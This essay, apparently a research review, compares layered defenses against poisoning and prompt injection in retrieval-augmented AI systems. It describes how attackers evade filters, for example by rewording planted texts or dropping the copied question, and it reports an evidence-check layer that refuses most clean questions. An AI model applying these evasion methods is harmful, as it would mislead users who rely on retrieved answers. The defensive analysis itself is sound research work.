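An operator can combine checks on sources, comparisons between texts and limits on each passage's influence. The usual argument is that each stage offers evidence the others lack. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that a filter on the user's message doesn't examine the retrieved documents, while a check on the finished answer runs only after the model has read any injected instruction.

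Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRIS* that defending several stages makes the attacker's task harder. A planted text has to match the question, carry a false claim alongside the words that make it match, and make that claim plausible to the model. If a separate check covers each requirement, the same text has to pass all of them, and a change that gets it past one check may set off another.

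### Multiplying the misses

Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.8 percent of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through. If all three miss the same attacks, 20 percent get through and two of the checks add nothing. If they miss entirely different attacks, none get through.

The general rule is

P(M₁, M₂, M₃) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · P(M₃ | M₁, M₂),

where M₁ means that check 1 misses the attack and P(M₂ | M₁) is the share that check 2 misses among the attacks that got past check 1. Those attacks tend to be the fluent ones that stay on topic, so they may be harder than average for check 2 as well. If the three factors are 20, 60 and 80 percent, 9.6 percent of attacks get through, 12 times the independent figure.

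Adding checks can also increase false alarms. Three checks that each flag 2 percent of clean texts will together flag between 2 and 6 percent. An operator can avoid this increase by removing a text only when two checks agree. If two such checks each catch 80 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, this rule would wrongly remove 0.04 percent of clean texts, but it would miss 36 percent of attacks, compared with 4 percent if either check could remove a text.

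An attack's overall success rate can also be found by multiplying the success rates of its steps. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a single record in an AI agent's memory. The agent retrieved it for 46.5 percent of later questions on the target topic and gave the attacker's response in 76.6 percent of those cases, so the attack succeeded 35.6 percent of the time overall. If one defense halved the retrieval rate and another halved the response rate, the overall rate would fall to 8.9 percent, provided that neither defense weakened the other.

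### Seven defenses tested separately

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives a baseline for individual defenses. The table groups its seven defenses by where they act and averages the Natural Questions results over two kinds of attack. Seven attacks plant a specific false answer, and six try to make the system refuse to answer. One of the six, Phantom, never succeeded against the undefended system, so the last column shows roughly how much each defense hurts performance when there is no working attack.

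| Defense | Where it acts | False answers | Refusals | Correct answers, Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78% | 61% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | Text of each document | 78% | 63% | 96% |
| Norm filter | Length of each document's vector | 78% | 62% | 96% |
| Paraphrasing | Question, before the search | 79% | 59% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | Generation | 50% | 4% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | Generation | 52% | 3% | 95% |
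| RobustRAG | Generation | 27% | 28% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | Ranking and generation | 4% | 1% | 82% |

The two document filters had almost no effect, the defenses at generation helped a good deal, and TrustRAG, the only defense that acts at two stages, did best by a wide margin. This supports layering, but it isn't a fair comparison of the stages. Both document filters look for unusual text or vectors, and none of the seven defenses checks provenance. The norm filter also had little to detect, because the system ranked texts by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length and so gives attackers no reason to make it unusual.

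The benchmark ran TrustRAG as a whole, so these results can't show how much its clustering and its use of the model's knowledge each contributed. TrustRAG was less effective in the tests by Yu and colleagues, where it barely reduced attack success. It also lowered accuracy by 17 points in the Phantom test, more than any other defense except paraphrasing.

### Measured stacks compared with the prediction

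Researchers can measure what each layer adds by switching layers off and repeating the attack. Three studies report enough figures to compare the layers' combined effect with the product of their separate effects.

TRIS, the system built by Bin Munir and colleagues, filters 50 retrieved texts before they reach the model. It embeds the texts with a second embedding model, clusters them into three groups and keeps the largest. It also removes texts whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. A language model then checks each remaining text against what it learned in training, and keeps any text it cannot assess.

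*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a retrieval filter with a conflict check at generation. The filter removes a text only if two tests both flag it. One test looks for unusually tight clusters, and the other compares the text's entities and relations with those in ten verified documents. The conflict check asks the model whether each text fits the question, the other texts and the model's own knowledge.

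To defend against injected instructions, the chatbot framework of Ahmed and colleagues screens the user's message, labels each part of the context by source while scanning retrieved chunks for commands, and checks the answer before the user receives it.

For each stack, the prediction is

ASR₀ × (ASR₁ / ASR₀) × (ASR₂ / ASR₀) × …,

where ASR₀ is the attack success rate with no defense and ASR₁, ASR₂ and so on are the rates with one layer at a time. It assumes that each layer removes the same share of attacks whatever the others do.

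| Stack | Attack | No defense | Each layer alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, clustering and overlap | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 67% | 33%, 4% | 2% | 3% |
| TRIS, all three layers | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 67% | 33%, 4%, 68% | 2% | 9% |
| TRIS, clustering and language model | PoisonedRAG, white-box | 74% | 57%, 71% | 55% | 28% |
| SeCon-RAG | PoisonedRAG, all retrieved texts poisoned | 98% | 56%, 25% | 14% | 8% |
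| Chatbot framework | Injected instructions | 71% | 44%, 52%, 39% | 17% | 11% |

Three of the five did better than the product of the individual rates. In the chatbot framework, a likely reason is that the layers specialise. The screening of user messages never examines documents, which carried about a third of the test attacks (100 of 284). It therefore misses different attacks from the other layers, so the combined rate falls below the product.

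Together, the three layers cut attack success by 60.1 points, less than the 79.6-point sum of their separate reductions (27.2, 19.6 and 32.8). This contradicts Ahmed and colleagues' description of the combined effect as greater than the sum of the layers' contributions. Attack success was originally 71.4 percent, so no stack could have cut it by more than 71.4 points. An operator worried only about poisoned documents should ignore the layer that screens users' messages. Without that layer, 22.4 percent of the mixed attacks succeeded.

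TRIS beat the prediction by the most in the white-box test, where the language-model check barely reduced attack success alone but halved it after clustering. The number of planted texts that survive filtering could explain this. In a separate experiment with 50 retrieved texts, the attack on the undefended system succeeded 66 percent of the time with five planted texts, 54 percent with three and 0 percent with one. A filter that removed two of the five would therefore lower success only to 54 percent, but two filters that each removed a different two would leave one text and stop the attack. This benefit disappears against single-document attacks like CorruptRAG, which don't rely on several planted texts.

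Adding a layer can also make attacks more successful. On Natural Questions, black-box attack success rose from 3 to 9 percent when the language-model check was added to the other two defenses. That difference of six questions in 100 could be chance, but on HotpotQA the rate rose from 12 to 31 percent. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the check discarding clean passages whose wording differed from what the model expected. The timings suggest that the check may not have run the same way each time. The full stack took about 15 seconds per question, but the overlap and language-model checks without clustering took 0.15 seconds, too little time for a model to judge dozens of texts.

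The SeCon-RAG result is harder to interpret. The table lists an attack success rate of 8 percent for the complete system, but the paper's main comparison reports 3.6 percent in what appears to be the same setting. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the predicted and measured rates. It is clearer that the conflict check contributed more than the retrieval filter, since attack success rose to 56 percent without the check and to 25 percent without the filter. The complete system still answered 74 percent of questions correctly when every retrieved text was poisoned, so many of the answers probably came from the model's own knowledge.

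### Leave-one-out decoding

One layer can also make the others redundant. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, July 2026), a system unrelated to earlier work of the same name, first trains the retriever to rank genuine passages above rewritten versions that contain false facts, contradictions or bad reasoning. It then uses leave-one-out decoding, in which the model answers once with all the retrieved texts and then again with each text removed in turn.

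Each text i gets the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ),

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the text, ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the text is missing, and λ is 0.5. Suppose a planted text moves Mount Everest to Spain. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.7 and removing the text lowers uncertainty by 0.4, its score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A text whose removal changes nothing scores 0. The system drops the text with the highest score.

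When 10 percent of the Natural Questions samples had poisoned versions, attacks succeeded 10.1 percent of the time without a defense and 7.2 percent with the trained retriever. Leave-one-out decoding alone reduced the rate to zero, so adding the trained retriever did not lower it further. The trained retriever did put the right document in the top five for 31 percent of questions, up from 26 percent. At 5 percent poisoning, training the retriever raised the attack success rate from 6.1 to 9.1 percent.

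The zero success rate comes from an easy test, because the attacks were weak to begin with. The tests also contained only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. No successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 percent, and none in 190 with up to 1.6 percent. Kumar and colleagues planted at most one text per question and have not yet tested PoisonedRAG, which normally plants five. If two planted texts agree, removing either one leaves the false answer in place, so neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues describe a version that removes texts one after another, but they give no results for it.

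The method also fits the leave-policy example badly. The RAGShield measurements of altered figures suggest that answers of "five days" and "fifteen days" would have almost the same vector, so the planted text might score close to zero. Without an attack, the genuine policy could score highest because the answer depends on it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the system can discard the most informative passage this way.

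### Attackers who prepare for the layers

A defense layer can lose its value when the attack changes, as the overlap check in TRIS did. Alone, the check cut black-box attack success from 67 to 4 percent. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the part of each planted text that repeats the question, nearly all the texts still reached the top 50, but the check removed only 0.01 texts per question. Attack success against clustering and the overlap check together rose from 3 to 32 percent, about the same as against clustering alone. TriShieldRAG's ingestion filter failed in a similar way when an attacker changed only the formatting.

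Against this prepared attacker, the language-model check became the most useful addition. It lowered attack success on Natural Questions from 32 to 15 percent and raised correct answers from 43 to 61 percent. On HotpotQA, it reduced the planted texts that reached the model from 2.55 to 1.22 per question. The check had raised attack success in the earlier HotpotQA test, so a layer's average contribution against one attack is a poor predictor of its value against another. The mixed defense in MemPoison benefited from a similar division of labour.

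In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the language-model check kept every text it examined. It would probably also keep every text about a company's leave policy, so clustering would be the operator's only defense against reworded poison.

Designing layers to be independent doesn't guarantee that they will be. Bin Munir and colleagues gave the clustering step a different embedding model from the retriever's so that an attack optimised against one model would not automatically defeat the other. Under the reworded attack, switching the clustering step back to the retriever's model changed attack success from 32 to 33 percent on Natural Questions and from 44 to 53 percent on HotpotQA. Neither difference was statistically significant.

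### Separating instructions from data in practice

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports what looks like the strongest case for a single layer. The system protects an AI job-application scorer from instructions hidden in résumés. Three filters remove text that a browser would not display, restore disguised characters and redact phrases that look like commands. A separate layer puts the résumé between reserved markers and tells the model to treat everything inside as data.

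| Layers in use | Attacks that changed the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redacting commands | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Markers alone | 0% |
| All filters and markers | 0% |

Barach attacked a fixed program rather than a language model. The program obeys commands outside the markers and never obeys those inside, so the zero follows from that rule. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the markers only partly, but still argues that the ranking of markers above filters should carry over. The experiment provides no evidence for that ranking, because it depends on the same rule.

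Ahmed and colleagues tested source labels on real models. Much like Barach's markers, the labels indicate which parts of the context the model may take instructions from. With GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the labels and a scan of retrieved chunks together reduced average attack success from 71.4 to 51.8 percent, the smallest effect of the framework's three layers. Many of those attacks came from the user's message, so the comparison with Barach's markers is loose, but the result gives little reason to expect attack success to fall to zero.

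The results for the filters are more informative, although they depend on the mix of attacks. The 72 attacks used nine ways of delivering a command, with eight attacks each. Removing undisplayed text defeats six of the nine, which leaves 24 attacks, or 33.3 percent. Half of those use familiar wording that the other filters can restore and redact, so 12 remain, or 16.7 percent. All 12 use wording that Barach chose to avoid the filter, and an applicant who wrote such a command in visible text would have got past the filters every time.

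Barach argues that this puts the attacker in a difficult position, since human readers can easily see visible commands and software can detect traces of hidden ones. The argument is convincing for résumés, which an employer may open, but weaker for a document store with thousands of files that nobody reads after upload. Markers would also not stop a false qualification in plain text.

### What the layers cost

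The studies measure costs differently, so the table shows the closest available figures.

| System | Attacker | Effect on legitimate use | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Kumar and colleagues) | Unaware of the defense; one planted text | Right document in the top five: 32% to 31% at 10% poisoning, 32% to 27% at 30% | Six model calls instead of one |
| TRIS | Unaware, or rewords the text to avoid the overlap check | Correct answers under the main attack, compared with no attack or defense: 74% and 76% on Natural Questions, 58% and 74% on HotpotQA | 12 ms; 15 to 19 seconds with the language-model check |
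| SeCon-RAG | Unaware | Correct answers without an attack rose from 75% to 83% on HotpotQA with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model | 23 seconds more per batch than TrustRAG in one test |
| Chatbot framework | Unaware | Blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless questions | 61 ms |
| ResumeShield | Half the attacks worded to avoid the filters | Flagged none of 32 clean résumés | 0.5 ms per document |

The 4.8 percent of harmless questions reported as affected when the chatbot framework uses all three layers is probably too low. Screening user messages alone affected 5.1 percent, and the other two layers together affected 7.4 percent. A question counts if any layer blocks or alters it, so combining all three should not produce a lower figure than either. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the source labels stopping injections before the final audit, but harmless questions contain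 no injections. An operator would do better to plan for at least 7.4 percent.

Clustering in TRIS also removes a lot of genuine text. Under the reworded attack on Natural Questions, it discarded about 17 of the 50 texts retrieved per question, and only two or three of those were planted. Most of the other 14 or 15 may have been irrelevant, but a question that depends on two documents can easily lose one of them. That would fit the larger drop in accuracy on HotpotQA.

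To limit the delay, Bin Munir and colleagues recommend running the language-model check only when clustering and the overlap check give different results, which happened on 21 percent of HotpotQA questions. A planted text that passes both of those checks therefore never reaches the language model. In one of their examples, the planted text copied the style of the genuine Wikipedia passage and changed only the answer. It did not repeat the question, and it clustered with the clean passages. They attribute most of the remaining successful attacks on HotpotQA to texts of this kind.

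## Whether an early filter gives later stages false assurance

Running a slow check only when the faster ones disagree makes sense if a text that passes the fast checks is less likely to be poisoned. If an attacker has learned to pass them, the later stages work under false assurance, meaning they rely on an earlier check that did not exclude the attack. Software has this problem when a later stage works only if the filter has already removed most of the poison. Evaluations have it when one filter stops the test attack but the success is attributed to the whole system. People may have it too, if they read a text less carefully once it is marked as screened.

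### How much safer accepted text is

Suppose a share π of the documents offered to a store is poisoned. A filter misses a share m of the poisoned documents and wrongly rejects a share f of the clean ones. The chance that an accepted document is poisoned is then

P(poisoned | accepted) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is poisoned, and the filter catches 90 percent of the poisoned documents and rejects no clean ones. About 1 accepted document in 10,000 is then poisoned, a tenth of the unscreened rate. If the attacker learns to pass the filter every time, the miss rate m rises from 0.1 to 1 and the poisoned share returns to 1 in 1,000. The documents are still labeled "accepted", so anyone who takes that label to mean a 1 in 10,000 risk underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. If only half of the attacks adapt, m is 0.55, and an accepted document is a little over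 half as likely to be poisoned as an unscreened one.

Dropping a later check because an early filter works can become a mistake once the attacker adapts. Suppose a second check costs $1 per document and would stop any poisoned document, and each poisoned document that gets through costs the company $5,000. Without the filter, the expected loss is $5 per document, so the second check is worth its price. The filter cuts the expected loss to 50 cents, so dropping the second check saves money. After the attacker learns to evade the filter, the expected loss returns to $5, but the operator sees no reason to restore the check because the filter doesn't flag the attacks it misses.

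The gain also depends on the kind of attack. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the four-stage screening in Aegis, a memory system for AI agents made by Karunanidhi's own company. The screening caught 83.2 percent of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5 percent of harmless texts chosen for their suspicious-looking words. But it blocked none of the 360 false memories, which were ordinary sentences with wrong facts. Those memories made up about 1.2 percent of the store and cut the agent's accuracy on 120 questions from 85 to 30 percent. If poisoned texts were half injections and half false facts, the filter would reduce the poisoned share of accepted text by a factor of only about 1.7.

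An average over the store also understates the risk to a person whose question an attacker has targeted, because the search retrieves the texts that match that question. Suppose an attacker plants five texts for one question and the filter has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each. At least one text survives 41 percent of the time. If the attack succeeds at the rates Zou and colleagues measured on Natural Questions for different numbers of poisoned texts, it would work about 22 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for their original attack with five texts and no filter. A tenfold cut in poisoned texts would therefore reduce successful attacks by a factor of only four or five.

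### The three rings of TriShieldRAG

The most detailed evidence on false assurance comes from *TriShieldRAG*, in which Mohanty, Patel and colleagues built and attacked a defense of three "rings".

Ring 1, the ingestion filter, scores each document for repetitive wording, suspicious patterns and distance from the rest of the store, and blocks it if the combined score is 0.5 or more. The pattern score adds 0.5 if the document contains the target question word for word, 0.4 if it is short and contains a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses stock phrases that claim authority.

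Ring 2 gives each retrieved text d a trust score,

trust(d) = 0.45 · prov(d) + 0.35 · c(d) + 0.20 · rel(d),

and drops texts that score below 0.35. Here prov(d) rates the source, c(d) is the share of the text's words that also appear in the other retrieved texts, and rel(d) is the search engine's relevance score.

In Ring 3, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 3B) answer from the texts that remain. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the texts, searches again and returns the result of a second vote.

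Mohanty and colleagues used the poisoned texts published with PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 questions per dataset, and retrieved five texts at a time. They also tested an attacker who left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title. This attacker wrote no new poisoned text and needed no access to the search software.

| Dataset | Attack | Success, no defense | Success, TriShieldRAG |
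|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Avoids Ring 1 | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Avoids Ring 1 | 86% | 85% |

The defense looks excellent against the original attack, but when an attacker avoided a single surface pattern, it gave no protection on HotpotQA and made the attack slightly more successful on Natural Questions.

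### Crediting the whole system with one filter's success

Ring 1 produced nearly all of the drop from 79 to 1 percent. It blocked the poison for 99 of the 100 questions, which left almost none for the other two rings to catch. All 500 poisoned documents scored exactly 0.5 because each contained its target question. If the rule had blocked only scores above 0.5, it would have blocked none of them. With the question removed, the documents scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and all of them passed.

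The decisive pattern also depends on which question the attacker has targeted, information that an ingestion filter normally lacks when a document arrives. To detect the pattern, an operator would have to give the filter a list of likely questions or run it after the search. Mohanty and colleagues treat screening at upload and after the search as equivalent, which seems wrong for this pattern.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports the same problem. With all three of its defense layers on, attacks designed to get past individual layers did not succeed in a majority of runs for any question. But the provenance filter had already removed every planted chunk, so the test could not show whether the later layers worked. The thesis also tested every combination of layers against an attack on the knowledge graph, using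 72 poisoned and 78 clean questions. The evidence check in the table is the last layer, which withholds an answer if the cited passages don't support it.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Evidence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
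| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The evidence check mostly refused to answer, with or without an attack, so the attack success rates alone don't show that it caught the last few attacks the filter missed. In these runs, it never identified a contradiction, only a lack of support. With the filter on, adding the check lowered the share of correct answers on poisoned questions from 85.7 to 19.4 percent.

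How much the filter and the evidence check each add depends on whether the other is running. The filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points on its own, but by only 14.8 points when the evidence check was already on.

In experiments on TRIS, the three-layer filter from the previous section, Bin Munir and colleagues raised the number of planted texts per question to as many as 20, and attack success stayed at 4 percent. The test appears to have used the original attack, which the overlap check catches almost perfectly, so we can learn little from it about how the clustering step would handle 20 reworded texts. This weakens their interpretation of the result as a sign that heavier poisoning can't overwhelm the system.

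### How much poison the trust ranking can tolerate

Rings 2 and 3 work only if clean texts dominate the results, which Ring 1 was supposed to ensure. Mohanty and colleagues first assumed that the trust ranking would hold until the poison fraction reached 0.5, then tested this by controlling how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned. The table gives averages for Natural Questions. The last column is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

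| Poisoned texts among five | Words shared with other texts, poisoned / clean | Trust score, poisoned / clean | Poisoned trust score with an ordinary source rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 / 0.534 | 0.388 / 0.555 | 0.568 |
| 2 | 0.633 / 0.501 | 0.426 / 0.545 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.660 / 0.435 | 0.436 / 0.525 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.673 / 0.333 | 0.441 / 0.493 | 0.621 |

With one poisoned text, clean texts share slightly more words with the rest of the results than the poisoned text does. With two, the poisoned texts share far more, because they support the same claim and repeat the same terms. Interpolating between the two rows gives a crossover at a poison fraction of 0.214, compared with 0.251 for HotpotQA and 0.558 for MS-MARCO. With five texts, word sharing therefore favors the attacker once two are poisoned, or three on MS-MARCO.

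MS-MARCO probably tolerates more poison because its clean passages are web snippets full of shared boilerplate. The result surprised Mohanty and colleagues, who had used their proposed formula for the crossover to predict a value below 0.214 for MS-MARCO. They withdrew the formula after the measurement, so an operator would have to measure the crossover on their own store.

The trust ranking as a whole failed less completely, since clean texts kept a higher average trust score than poisoned texts in every mixture. On Natural Questions, a poisoned text ranked first for 2 percent of questions when three of the five texts were poisoned. When four were poisoned, one ranked first for 32 percent of questions on Natural Questions, 63 percent on HotpotQA and 12 percent on MS-MARCO.

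But clean texts stayed ahead only because the experiment had labelled the poison. Ring 2 gave the planted documents a source rating of 0.1 and ordinary documents 0.5. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since an operator who could label the attacker's documents would hardly need the defense. The lower rating reduced each planted document's trust score by 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18 points. The last column adds those points back, and the average poisoned text then scores higher than the average clean one in every mixture. Ring 2 therefore needed an earlier stage to identify the poison, but Ring 1 had let all of it through.

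Other defenses also depend on a clean majority. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when the results included one poisoned text, but none when they included five. The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* normally starts with 15 texts to supply five, so poisoned texts make up a smaller share before filtering starts. Accuracy began to decline when the attacker planted more than seven texts per question, and seven is just under half of 15.

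TRIS also failed when it retrieved only five texts, with attack success between 85 and 93 percent. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few texts. TRIS may also have failed because it passes on the original results if its filters reject all of them. If planted texts filled all five places, TRIS would send them all to the model even if it detected every one.

### Agreement among models that read the same texts

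With Ring 1 out of the way, Mohanty and colleagues measured how Ring 3 behaved on Natural Questions as the poison fraction rose.

| Poisoned texts among five | Attack success | Average agreement among models | Questions for which the system discarded a clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 of 100 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
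| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every text was poisoned, and in that case 99 percent of attacks succeeded. Three models that read five texts with the same false claim will usually repeat it, so high agreement shows that the texts are consistent but not that they are true. The second search starts only when the models disagree, so it is least likely to start when every text is poisoned and other evidence is most needed.

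Mohanty and colleagues overstate the pattern when they describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement fell as the first three poisoned texts were added and jumped only with the fifth. Across the six rows, the correlation between agreement and attack success is about −0.23. Low agreement is a weak sign that the evidence is mixed, and high agreement can occur with either a clean set or a fully poisoned one.

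They attribute the extra harm on Natural Questions to a chain of failures in which Ring 2 ranks the clean texts lowest, the models disagree, and Ring 3 discards those clean texts before voting again. The table supports little of this. The system never discarded a clean text when three or more of the five texts were poisoned, and the 62 percent success rate in the main experiment is about the same as the table's rate for three poisoned texts. The system discarded clean texts most often when there was no attack, because the three models worded the same fact differently.

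A change of models is a likelier explanation. The undefended system used one model, and TriShieldRAG used a panel of three. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. The results for individual questions fit this explanation. When asked who proposed evolution in 1859, TriShieldRAG gave the attacker's answer, Albert Einstein, in all four trials, and the undefended system never did. The panel helped on other questions. The undefended system always gave "firewall" as the general term for malicious software, and TriShieldRAG never did. Running the panel with Rings 1 and 2 switched off would show how much of the six-point difference comes from the models, but Mohanty and colleagues leave that comparison to a later version.

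They had hoped that models from three companies would make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this is a poor assumption even without poisoned texts. It compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7 percent expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so replacing the panel with more accurate models may not help.

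In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted. An operator who pays for several models should compare their vote with the strongest model alone. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that isolation is a better source of independence than a choice of vendors.

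The experiment used only one embedding model and one panel, with four trials on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA. The tests with a fixed number of poisoned texts were single runs without an undefended comparison. In addition, the Ring 1 detector that measures a document's distance from the rest of the store had not been fitted, so it gave every document a score of zero. A working version might have caught some of the adapted texts. The lack of protection appeared on both datasets, but the extra harm appeared only on Natural Questions.

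### The cost of avoiding the filter

Defenders of early filters can reply that a filter is useful even if careful attackers can evade it. It stops everyone who copies a published attack, leaves later stages with fewer texts to examine, and forces the remaining attackers to give up any technique the filter detects.

TriShieldRAG's results support this reply more than its developers acknowledge. Copying the question into each document helped the poison rank highly. When the attacker left the question out, success against the undefended system fell from 79 to 56 percent on Natural Questions. The paper's main comparison, 62 percent with the defense against 56 without, covers only attacks that leave the question out. An operator deciding whether to install the defense should compare 62 percent with 79, because an attacker facing no filter would include the question. By that comparison, the defense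 reduced attack success by 17 points, even though Rings 2 and 3 may have offset some of the gain.

On HotpotQA the same comparison gives 85 percent against 89, a gain of only four points. A better way of evading the filter could also reduce how much attack success is lost. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the question instead of removing it, attack success against an undefended system fell from 55 to 45 percent on Natural Questions but rose from 70 to 77 percent on HotpotQA. The loss from evading a filter therefore varies by dataset, and sometimes there is none.

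TRIS also shows that later stages can keep working after an early check fails. After the rewording defeated the overlap check, clustering still cut attack success from 45 to 32 percent on Natural Questions and from 77 to 44 percent on HotpotQA, and the language-model check reduced the Natural Questions figure further. The main difference from TriShieldRAG is probably the number of texts. TRIS had 50 to compare, so five planted ones made up at most a tenth. Its last check also judges each text separately, so agreement among planted texts doesn't affect the result.

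Early filters are therefore reasonable as long as the operator expects them only to reduce the number of attacks and designs the later stages to handle those that get through.

### People and programs that skip later checks

It is unknown whether people relax later checks because an early filter exists. The effect is plausible, especially for reviewers with long queues, but none of the studies discussed here measures it, and the building-regulations thesis lists practitioners' behavior among the things it did not examine.

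The thesis's results do suggest that a relaxed reader would get little warning. When its system answered from a poisoned store, accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points. The model also rated its own confidence on a scale of 1 to 5. With the poisoned store, it still rated three-quarters of its answers 5, but only 62 percent of those were correct, compared with 91 percent with a clean store.

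Skipped checks are easier to document in software, because developers write down the rule for skipping them. In Aegis, a language model examines a new memory only if it comes from an untrusted or unknown source, will be shared with other agents, or has triggered a simpler rule-based detector. A private memory from a trusted channel that passes the detector never gets the more thorough check. TRIS likewise skips its language-model check when its two cheaper checks agree. Mohanty and colleagues suggest saving money by running Ring 3 only when the first two rings leave some doubt. But the adapted documents scored well below Ring 1's threshold, so an attacker who evaded Ring 1 could also avoid Ring 3.

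Passing an early test can even override a later test that flags the text. The retrieval filter that Si and colleagues built removes a text only when both of its tests flag it, so an attacker who can reliably pass one test can ignore the other.

Sending a random sample of apparently safe texts to the most compute-intensive check would reduce this risk and add a predictable amount of computation. If the system samples 5 percent of these texts, an attacker can't be sure of avoiding that check by looking harmless to the lighter ones. The sample would also let the operator estimate how much the lighter checks miss, provided that the heavier check can recognize the attack.

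### Rescreening, testing and limits per source

A verdict on a document applies only to the text that the filter examined. Chunking, editing and rejoining all produce new text. An operator can store each verdict with a hash of the exact text, the version of the detector and a short description of what it tested, such as "no injected instructions found". If the human-resources officer changes "five" to "fifteen", the hash no longer matches and the system screens the policy again. The description matters because a later stage shouldn't treat a document as fact-checked when it has only passed an injection test. Cached answers need the same treatment, since an answer based on a poisoned document can keep reaching users after the system removes the document.

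A late stage can only be tested on poisoned texts that reach it, so the tester has to switch off the earlier stages or use texts known to pass them. Mohanty and colleagues ran every document through Ring 1 before reporting any result for their adapted attack, and stopped the experiment unless all of them passed. Otherwise, a few documents blocked by Ring 1 could have made the later rings look more effective than they were. Testing every combination of three stages takes eight runs, which is a much smaller burden than deploying a stage that mostly refuses to answer.

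These tests should also count the errors that a defense causes. Dahal and Xiong reviewed the HotpotQA answers that changed when they switched on their version of TrustRAG, with one poisoned text per question. The defense prevented the model from endorsing the attacker's claim in 16 cases and caused it to endorse the claim in six others. Their simplest defense, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised endorsement of false claims from 35 to 61 percent.

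Limits per source address the poison fraction directly. Mohanty and colleagues suggest a limit on how many of the top-k texts can come from one source, and Karunanidhi suggests a cap on the share of untrusted content. Neither proposal comes with a test, but Karunanidhi's experiments give a good reason to prefer a cap to a lower score for untrusted sources. Aegis adds a weighted trust rating to each memory's similarity score, so an untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one only if its similarity to the question is higher by more than

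w_t · Δτ / w_s,

where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity and Δτ is the difference in trust ratings, here 0.7. With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the margin was 0.175. The planted memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the penalty had no measurable effect. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, the margin rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered from 30 to 47.5 percent. But when the genuine evidence came from an untrusted channel, the same setting excluded all of it, and accuracy without any attack dropped from 86 to 4 percent.

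A cap would avoid both extremes, because a very close match couldn't give the attacker more places and untrusted evidence could still fill the places reserved for it. In TriShieldRAG's tests, attacks succeeded 13 percent of the time with one poisoned text among five and 42 percent with two, so limiting each source to one text could help considerably against an attacker who controls a single account. That limit would not help against an attacker with five accounts, or against CorruptRAG, which needs only one text. It could also prevent the system from answering the question about leave in the Lyon office if the staff handbook and the Brussels policy both come from human resources. A limit of two would let both documents through, but it would also admit a second poisoned text from any account the attacker controls.
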